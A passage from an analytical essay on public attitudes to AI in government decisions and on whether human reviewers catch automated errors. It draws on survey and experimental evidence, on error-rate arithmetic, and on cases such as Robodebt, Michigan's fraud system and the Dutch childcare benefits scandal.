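General surveys make the public look more hostile to AI than experiments do. In a representative German survey from 2023, only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions. Yet participants in the wind-power experiment rated the hybrid arrangement nearly as highly as the human one. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people become more pragmatic when they consider a concrete problem. Another likely reason is that a question about "AI in political decisions" leaves open whether the AI advises politicians or replaces them.

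In a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, 25 per cent of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. No government has proposed going that far. Support was 43 per cent in the Netherlands and 19 per cent in Portugal. Germans were more favourable than the European average, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent figure from 2023. Opinion may have changed, or the two questions may have measured different things.

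The differences between world regions are larger still. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes. One of them analysed a survey covering 142 countries and found that concern about harm from AI was 49 per cent in Latin America and 47 per cent in North America, but only 11 per cent in East Asia. These figures are about AI in general, so someone who expects it to do little harm might still want an official to decide her benefit claim.

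Describing a whole country as trusting or sceptical is also risky. Germans were less willing to accept facial recognition than people in China, the United States or Britain, with 38 per cent accepting it. But in a comparison of Germany, Estonia and Sweden by Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), Germans had the most trust in automated decisions in public administration and saw the least risk in them.

Most of the studies that Biały and colleagues review suggest that people who distrust their government also tend to distrust its use of AI. In Thailand, trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government itself, and researchers in Taiwan found that trust in political leaders and local government carried over to the AI systems they used. In the wind-power experiment, people who trusted politicians gave higher ratings whether or not AI was involved. An official who adopts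 an AI system because the public distrusts officials may therefore find that the public distrusts the system too.

Reassuring people about government AI projects may not do much to increase their trust or support. In a 2023 Belgian experiment, telling people about ethical AI practices had little effect on either. Their existing trust in government and AI and their privacy concerns were better predictors of both.

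People who have experienced unequal treatment can compare humans and algorithms differently, because they have more reason to distrust a human official. In the RAND experiment's benefits case, the gap between the algorithm and the humans was 31 percentage points among non-Hispanic white respondents and 25 among everyone else. Treyger and colleagues also cite research in which Black respondents, at least in some circumstances, saw algorithmic law enforcement as fairer than law enforcement by humans. But in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 61 per cent of Black Americans thought that criminal risk scores were unfair to people seeking parole, compared with 49 per cent of white Americans.

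Many of these figures are old. The surveys of 2018 to 2020 and all three German experiments, on the budget, vaccines and wind power, were done before ChatGPT made AI a familiar tool. The wind-power study appeared in 2026, but its participants answered in the summer of 2022. Greater familiarity could have made people more comfortable with automated decisions or more aware of how they go wrong, and these studies cannot show which.

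### What the ratings actually measure

Researchers often use the same questions to measure different things. In the EU budget experiment, half of the measure of output legitimacy consisted of questions about whether participants accepted a decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it. Lünich and Kieslich used the same three questions, added a fourth about recognising the decision, and called the combined measure the legitimacy of the decision.

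Agreement with a decision is a poor test of its legitimacy, because a court or a benefits agency has to be able to make decisions that people dislike, and legitimacy matters most when people accept those decisions anyway. A participant who disagrees with vaccinating prisoners first may still believe that the commission had every right to choose that policy. This could be why the decision-maker seemed to matter so little in the vaccine study. In the wind-power experiment, too, people's attitudes to wind power predicted their acceptance of the decision far better than the use of AI did, and also predicted how fair they thought the process was.

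Trust is also different from perceived legitimacy. Participants in the vaccine study trusted the commission slightly more than the computer system, but their trust in the decision-maker was practically unrelated to how legitimate they thought its decision was. Someone can trust a system to calculate correctly without thinking it should decide, or accept an official's authority while doubting her competence. Biały and colleagues find that the word "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper they reviewed, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it.

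Whether people rate AI or humans higher can depend on which quality they are asked about. In a study of the United States tax authority, Ingrams and colleagues (2022) found that people saw AI as more competent but human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. A single score for "attitudes to AI" would hide this difference.

Participants also often learn little about the decision-makers, usually only that "an algorithm" or "officials" decided. One person may picture a simple formula and another a chatbot, and they may imagine the official as anyone from a patient expert to an overworked clerk. In RAND's benefits case, the human version briefly mentioned agency officials but attributed the final flagging of the claim to the agency's "application review process". Some participants may have compared an algorithm with a bureaucracy rather than with a particular person.

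The participants in the EU budget and RAND experiments also did not learn how often each decision-maker got things wrong, so any preference for the human may partly reflect a guess that humans are more accurate. Some experiments reduce this guesswork by stating error rates, and others vary how closely the human reviews the case.

The decisions in these experiments were also hypothetical. Nobody in the RAND experiment lost a benefit, and nobody in the German experiments was about to have a wind turbine built near their home. Real claimants might care more about having a person to talk to, or they might care only about being paid.

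Finally, the evidence comes from a narrow range of countries and researchers. The United States accounts for 28 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, and Germany and Britain for about 9 per cent each. Lünich is an author of all three of the large German experiments described here, which share many questions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had found the same results with their own measures.

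## The view that a human catches the system's mistakes

In RAND's benefits experiment, most people thought the algorithm might make too many incorrect decisions. People with that worry have a reason to want an official involved, since the official might catch the mistakes, and researchers can check whether officials do.

There are two good reasons to expect a human to catch the system's mistakes. First, an official can learn facts the system doesn't have. For example, a woman claiming a disability benefit may have an illness that comes and goes, and may have ticked "can climb stairs" on a good day. A system that uses only the form will get her case wrong, however well it is designed, but an official who phones her might not. Second, officials make their mistakes separately, while a fault in one system can affect every case it handles.

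### An example with 100,000 cases

Suppose an agency's officials decide 100,000 cases a year, and each decision has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The agency can expect about 10,000 errors a year. The standard deviation is about 95, so the total will almost always lie between 9,700 and 10,300.

A system could do the same work with an error rate of 6 per cent. But there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a fault, such as a wrong rule or a corrupted data feed, that makes it err in half of all cases. Its expected number of errors is

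0.95 × 6,000 + 0.05 × 50,000 = 8,200

| | Normal year | Year with a fault | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | about 10,000 | – | 10,000 |
| System | 6,000 | 50,000 | 8,200 |

The system makes fewer errors on average, but in its worst year it makes five times as many as the officials usually do. An agency might reasonably accept 1,800 more errors on average to avoid that risk. If a tribunal that can hear 10,000 appeals a year received 50,000, some claimants would lose their homes while they waited.

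The example flatters the officials, though, because real officials' mistakes are connected. An official who doubts claims about back pain will probably doubt the next one too, so her errors fall on whichever claimants with back pain happen to reach her. Officials also train together, follow the same guidance and may share the same prejudices. If *n* is the number of cases, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the standard deviation of the total is

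√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

This gives the figure of 95 if there is no correlation, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 3,000. Real officials' decisions sometimes shift in the same direction at the same time, as those of the Swiss asylum judges did when asylum was prominent in the news.

A system also has the advantage that a single repair can stop all the errors a fault causes. If the agency discovers the fault after 10,000 cases, the system will have made 5,000 errors, and the agency can expect another 5,400 in the remaining 90,000 cases. The total of 10,400 is close to the officials' usual total. Finding the fault need not take much work. A random sample of 200 decisions would normally contain about 12 errors, but about 100 if the system were faulty. Most of the danger comes from a fault that nobody notices for a long time, or that the people checking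 the decisions cannot recognise.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency let its system decide fraud cases alone from October 2013 to August 2015. The state later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures, which allow a comparison between decisions made by the computer alone and decisions in which staff took part.

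| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of just over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). The 85 per cent figure covers about twice as many cases.

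The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, but the investigators had one clear way to help, because the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). That contact could matter a great deal. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, and asking someone what happened is a sensible way to learn about intent.

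The investigators missed many errors. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of those 14,454 decisions. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks for which she reported no wages. The United States Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

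The staff had therefore relied on the same bad inference as the computer, and a person who accepted the rule could not correct it. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. An official with enough time and a working telephone number for the claimant could have caught such mistakes the first time.

The agency also reversed findings when employers failed to supply a weekly breakdown of wages, as they often did, so some of the claimants in those cases may really have been working. But an agency that accuses people of fraud needs evidence, and here it didn't have enough.

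### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar inference. To recover overpayments, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported with tax records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that when claimants did not respond or left gaps, the system used a fortnightly average of their income from the tax records.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax records show $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and the system calculates a debt.

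The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023.

The commission's findings strongly support human review. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes its conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online phase of the scheme calculated debts and notified people of them. Debts based on incorrect data went out without review. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because it could not depart from its rules, whatever a person's circumstances. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*,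 the lawyer Raymond Sun says the commission's key message is that "there should have been a human in the loop."

An officer who telephoned the woman and asked for her payslips would have found no debt, but one who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the debt, because $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. The method itself was wrong, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

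Parts of the scheme also involved staff. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for these payments, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" as the scheme's first version, and BTW Media describes later versions as involving staff more. The system introduced in July 2016 took over parts of the work that compliance officers had done by hand. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017), the acting ombudsman found that it did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the earlier manual process. This finding means that automation was not the source of every weakness in the scheme, but it does not show that officers had been raising as many false debts, because a discrepancy is only a mismatch for someone to investigate.

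The ombudsman examined the system in 2017, also judged it capable of calculating debts accurately, and did not stop it. Tribunal members did catch the mistake. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that they struck down income averaging in numerous individual appeals, yet the scheme carried on until 2019. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the same error continued to affect other people.

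To address this failure to learn from individual cases, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Correcting a single case does far more good when it leads the agency to repair the system.

### A reviewer who shares the error

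In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials made decisions with the help of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and their decisions discriminated against minority groups (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*). The scandal shows that a human with the final say can fail to stop discrimination, but not how often this happens, because nobody reports on the bad recommendations that officials reject.

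The officials might have failed for two reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily, which psychologists found in cockpits and hospitals long before governments began to use AI. A pilot may overlook a problem because no warning light came on, or act on a false warning although the other instruments contradict it. The other possible reason is that the officials already held the stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned "selective adherence".

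They tested both ideas in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and the researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No evidence of it | Not tested |
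| 904 citizens | No evidence of it | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts. They are weaker evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, because participants who deferred too easily to both would also have shown no automation bias.

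The result for the civil servants is hard to interpret. The researchers surveyed them shortly after the scandal and suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But the civil servants differed from the earlier participants in profession as well as timing, so training or experience could also explain the difference. If publicity about the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade.

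Selective adherence weakens the case for a human reviewer when the concern is discrimination. A system that has learned a prejudice from past decisions needs a reviewer who doesn't share it, but the same kind of officials who made those decisions now review the system's output.

### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision, but she can also spoil a right one. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the chance that she corrects a wrong decision and *s* the chance that she spoils a right one. Her involvement reduces the number of errors only if

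*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

or, rearranged, if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

| System's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to correct a wrong decision than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 6% | about 16 |
| 1% | 99 |

A more accurate system is harder to improve on. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of wrong decisions and wrongly overturns only 3 per cent of right ones. In a normal year in the example above, she would remove 1,800 of the system's 6,000 errors but add 2,820 new ones. In a year with the fault, she would cut the errors from 50,000 to 36,500. Across both possibilities, the expected number of errors would rise slightly, from 8,200 to about 8,500.

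In most years, such a reviewer adds about a thousand errors, but in a rare bad year she prevents many more than that. A random audit could provide much of the same protection while adding fewer errors, as long as the agency acts on what the auditors find.

### What happens when people can adjust a prediction

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a system's predictions and whether being able to adjust the predictions makes people more willing to use the system. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of American high-school students in a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each one, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions.

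Each participant chose between an algorithm's recommendation and another person's. The researchers told them that the two sources were equally accurate on average, and selected recommendations that differed by no more than two percentiles. The chosen recommendation became the final answer in one group, while participants in the other group could adjust it.

When participants had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also increased the average error from 17.4 percentiles without adjustments to 18.0 with them, a small but statistically significant difference.

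The reviewers changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving whatever appeared on the screen, but they often changed the wrong ones. They adjusted 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those with the largest. When they made a change, they moved the recommendations with smaller errors by an average of 11.3 percentiles and those with the largest errors by only 9.6. Sele and Chugunova conclude that these reviewers did not work as an "emergency brake".

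A likely reason is that the participants had only the information given to the algorithm. No one can predict a student's extraordinary score from an ordinary profile alone. The experiment therefore doesn't test the best argument for an official, which is that she can gather new information. The participants also lived in Switzerland and were judging American schools, so they had little expertise to draw on.

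The participants still favoured oversight. Asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75.3 on average. Either they did not realise that their adjustments were doing harm, or they wanted a human for some reason other than accuracy. The data are from autumn 2021, before chatbots became common, but none of the reasons for the reviewers' failure depends on the algorithm being old.

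### The wider experimental record

One experiment with students proves little about reviewers in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well humans alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In over 95 per cent of the combined arrangements, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is very close to a hybrid decision.

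The combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.23 standard deviations (both measured as Hedges' *g*).

The averages combine two opposite results. Where humans were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a loss of 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies show this pattern well, because the AI was equally accurate at both.

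| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override good advice because they can't tell. If true, this hypothesis would explain why a reviewer might improve a poor system's decisions but worsen a good one's.

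Whether a human is likely to improve on a system's public decisions depends on the system. A judge might well improve on a tool like the simple points score in Ben-Michael and colleagues' study, which misclassified more defendants than judges did. If the algorithm that outperformed New York judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation works as well in practice, a judge probably would not improve on it.

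In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) review 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Almost none of these papers were in their earlier review. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The margins of error for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so there is no clear sign that collaboration has become worse, but more capable AI has not removed the shortfall.

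The newer result calls for some caution because it comes from a preprint in which AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 measurements include the AI working alone, and only those can show whether a human and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments also measure speed and creative quality, not just accuracy, and some of their tasks, such as writing essays with an AI assistant, are very different from deciding benefit claims.

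The 2026 analysis suggests a better design. It found better results where humans and AI did different parts of a task, though it cannot establish that the division of labour caused them. In a benefits office, the system might calculate the award while an official interviewed the claimant about anything the form had missed. The official would then add information the system lacked, instead of having to guess when a calculation had gone wrong.

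None of these experiments directly tests the rare fault in the 100,000-case example. A system that suddenly errs half the time becomes much worse than most officials, and the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review suggests that a human would then help. But an official who has spent months with a reliable system may not notice the change.

### Child-welfare screeners and a broken score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test of something close to that situation. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

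For some time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that the tool should have shown. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool came into use.

The workers considered the tool's output but did not always follow it. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried a mandatory flag, but only 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations also tended to confirm their suspicions. Among the families investigated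 in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

This is the best evidence here that officials can resist a system's mistakes in real work. Unlike the Zurich students, the workers had heard the call, could look up the correct information in the underlying records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start after a tool is in place will do as well.

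The results also have limits. Of the families with a mistaken flag, 57 per cent were still investigated, though some may have needed it for reasons the score did not reflect. The workers showed no such clear resistance to overestimates when scores were below the highest range. Many of the errors were also small, so the displayed scores were still mostly informative.

The workers also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have detected it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score, but might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the records. As in Robodebt, people corrected individual cases while the fault remained. This was still valuable in Allegheny County because the workers corrected many of the cases as they came in, rather than years later on appeal.

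### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green acknowledges the Allegheny County result but thinks it is an exception. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone approve every recommendation. Seven policies go further and demand "meaningful" human involvement. They don't define it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to override the system, understand how it works and consider other information.

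He argues that the evidence is discouraging on all three. London police officers could reject a facial recognition system's matches, but judged three times as many matches correct as actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended for release. Explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation even when it is wrong. Automation bias can persist despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

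Some of Green's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes is hard to assess, for the same reasons as with other bail decisions. Many of the studies he cites are experiments on prediction, which give reviewers little chance to discover new facts. But the burden of proof should fall on the agency that relies on reviewers, and Green is right that policies rarely cite any evidence that reviewers can do what the policies require.

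His second criticism is that these policies make flawed systems look safe. Critics in Australia compared automated assessments of disability support with Robodebt. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, rejected the comparison because the assessments kept a human in the loop and allowed manual changes, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. That may be a real difference, but it depends on how often staff change a plan and whether their changes improve it.

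Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to show evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Agencies could not use an algorithm that violates rights or cannot be trusted, even with a human reviewer.

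Individual investigators in Michigan could hardly be expected to overturn the agency's method of averaging wages, but a public review of the kind Green proposes could examine whether the method was sound before it produced any accusations. Such a review might still miss a flaw, since an official watchdog examined Robodebt and judged that its calculations could be accurate. Green's review would come earlier than the Robodebt inquiries and could block a system outright, which they did not do, but it is impossible to say whether it would have found the flaw.

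### When catching mistakes justifies human involvement

A reviewer is useful to the woman claiming a disability benefit if the reviewer can learn something relevant that the system lacks. She might telephone the claimant, read a doctor's letter that never reached the database, or notice that a form contradicts itself. If the reviewer looks at the same data as a more accurate system and relies on her own impression, the experiments suggest that she will probably make the result worse.

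A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she learns. In Australian aged care, according to The New Daily (2026), a human assesses each person and enters the data, but an automated program calculates the support package and the assessor cannot override it. The assessor may supply better information, but she cannot correct a fault in the calculation. Reviewers need time as well, since an official with three minutes for each file has little chance of finding what the system missed.

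Catching mistakes does not always require an official in every case. Regular audits can detect a system-wide fault, and an agency could send unusual or disputed cases to someone who will investigate them properly. That might catch more mistakes than glancing at all 100,000 cases. The claimants who most need help may be the least likely to ask for it, so the agency would have to look for some of their cases itself.

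The hope that a human will catch mistakes is more plausible as an explanation of why people prefer human involvement than as a general justification for it. People have heard of systems that went badly wrong, but few have probably seen evidence that human reviewers can make good decisions worse. If this hope were the main reason people want a human involved, they should want one less after learning that the human makes the results less accurate. Some experiments have tested this directly.

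## The view that people misjudge both algorithms and officials

People may prefer a human official because they overrate officials, underrate algorithms, or forgive mistakes in a person that they would hold against a machine. On this view, these misjudgments explain the preference without justifying it, and accurate information should weaken it.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes "softer" forms of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which does better. The RAND and EU budget experiments gave no error rates, so they show at most a soft form. To test whether people choose a human even when the evidence shows that the algorithm does better, psychologists have often used forecasting tasks, where researchers know the right answers and can pay participants for accuracy.

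### Losing confidence after seeing an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants and a statistical model each predicted how real students had ranked against their classmates, using the same details, such as test scores and work experience. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus, which paid a dollar for each of ten predictions that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

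The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on the model. The same happened in a task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

One of the experiments more closely resembles a choice between a model and an official, because its 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger instead of between the model and themselves. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the stranger's results lowered confidence in the stranger by only about 0.2 points, even though the stranger made larger errors.

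This can explain only part of the preference. Participants who had seen no results from the model had more confidence in it than in the human, and few citizens have watched a benefits system make 15 decisions. But they may have heard about Robodebt, and a scandal like that shows people a system's errors but not the errors officials would have made. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappeared as the AI errors that participants saw got smaller or the human errors got larger.

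### Hoping for an exactly right answer

People may also prefer a human because they care more about whether an answer is exactly right than about how wrong it is. Psychologists call this diminishing sensitivity to error. An increase in error from 0 to 10 bothers people more than an increase from 10 to 20.

Dietvorst (2025) represents this in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* with a penalty of *e*^α for an error of size *e*. If α is 2, the penalty is the squared error, as in the usual measure of accuracy. If α is between 0 and 1, each extra unit of error adds less to the penalty than the one before.

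Suppose the correct award on every claim is 100. A system awards 90 every time. An official awards 100 on half the claims, 76 on a quarter and 124 on the other quarter.

| How much an error counts | System's average penalty | Official's average penalty | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error squared (α = 2) | 100 | 288 | System |
| The size of the error (α = 1) | 10 | 12 | System |
| The square root of the error (α = 0.5) | 3.16 | 2.45 | Official |
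| Any error counts as 1 (α close to 0) | 1 | 0.5 | Official |

The system is biased but has no noise, while the official is unbiased but very noisy. Her average error is larger, yet anyone whose α is below about 0.79 would choose her because, unlike the system, she is sometimes exactly right.

People do seem to think this way. In one of Dietvorst's 16 studies, participants learned how many spotted petals a garden's flowers had, from none to five. Five was the most common number, but the average was 3.2. When participants predicted the number for the next flower, 68 per cent answered within half a petal of five. Guessing five gave them the best chance of being exactly right but risked a large error. In two similar studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to choose the most common outcome, so confusion probably doesn't explain the choice.

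*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) links algorithm aversion to uncertainty. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, people preferred methods whose performance varied more, other things being equal, and were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. In *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, Dietvorst describes human forecasters as "a little worse on average, but they could do anything."

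Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. A claimant who receives 24 too little may miss her rent, while one who receives 10 too little may manage. If so, large errors should get extra weight, and the official is the worse choice.

The mechanism also explains little about yes-or-no decisions. If an asylum decision is simply right or wrong, all errors are the same size, so the formula favours whichever decision-maker is wrong less often, whatever the value of α. The mechanism applies better to decisions about amounts, such as awards and sentences.

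People can also be wrong about who is more likely to give a near-perfect answer. In the business school experiment, the average bonuses imply that the model came within five percentiles of the truth about 18 per cent of the time and the participants about 14 per cent. Anyone who chose the human in the hope of a near-perfect answer therefore chose the one less likely to give it.

A further explanation from Dietvorst, which Chicago Booth also reports, is that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm will meet some target, when they should ask whether it will do better than the human. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them. A citizen who cares only about accuracy makes the same mistake if she rejects a system because it gets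 6 per cent of claims wrong when officials get 10 per cent wrong.

### Overestimating how well we understand a judge

Critics often call algorithms black boxes, because nobody can see how they reach their answers. People find human decision-makers less mysterious, but may overestimate how well they understand them. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked participants to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), how well they understood how either a human (a judge, recruiter or radiologist) or an algorithm makes a particular decision. Half of the participants had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding.

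| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Is a job applicant suitable? | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the decision process lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, for both algorithms and humans, but far more for humans. The gap in ratings between judges and algorithms shrank from 1.4 points to 0.2. Before writing an explanation, people had apparently felt they knew how a judge thinks.

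Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does much the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. Only the first group showed a larger illusion for the judge than for the algorithm. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*).

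People can feel that they understand a human decision-maker without preferring one, though a further experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues linked this feeling to greater trust in human decisions. Protte and Mir Djawadi's *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) provides some evidence from behaviour. Participants could earn more by lying about a random draw, but risked a fine if an auditor caught them. They lied about as much to a human auditor as to a machine when the checking rules were clear, but more to the machine when the rules were vague. People may react differently to a machine mainly when they cannot tell how it works.

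People can also trust an algorithm because they wrongly think they understand it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, by Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, reports that merely believing an explanation is available can make people think they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. An agency could therefore win trust by offering explanations that few claimants read.

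### The same loan assessments from an analyst and a model

Most experiments let participants imagine that the human is more accurate. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, removed that possibility by showing people identical assessments attributed to different sources. Their 179 American participants saw ten loan applicants, a prediction of whether each would repay, and what actually happened. Half read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half that a statistical model had. In both versions, four of the ten predictions were wrong, all about applicants who had repaid.

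The researchers also varied who the errors affected. Some participants saw two men and two women wrongly assessed, while others saw four women wrongly assessed.

At the end, participants gave the model lower ratings on every question. The gaps were 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how understandable the predictions were and 0.53 for whether a bank should use the assessor. The ratings had not differed significantly before the first error. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people react more strongly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a person's.

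Some of these reactions are easier to defend than others. A model that wrongly rejects women will probably keep doing so at every bank that uses it, while one analyst can harm only the people whose applications she handles. That is a reason not to adopt the model, but it doesn't make the model's ten predictions less accurate than the analyst's, because both made the same predictions.

However, the study had only about 90 people in each group, so the fairness gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.62 standard deviations. Mok and colleagues also found that ratings fell more for the model than for the analyst after a first error that was part of a pattern against women. After a first error that was not part of such a pattern, the gaps were in the same direction but not significant. This comparison used even smaller groups. In a written comment, one participant who saw the analyst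 wrongly reject only women still called the analyst "very fair".

### Is it a double standard to expect more of a system?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they demand full explanations from algorithms but not from humans. Human decisions often depend on intuition, and people can make up reasons afterwards without realising it. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly gave them the other photograph. Most did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Zerilli and colleagues argued that if an official's reasons can be unreliable in this way, an algorithm should only have to give reasons as good as an official's.

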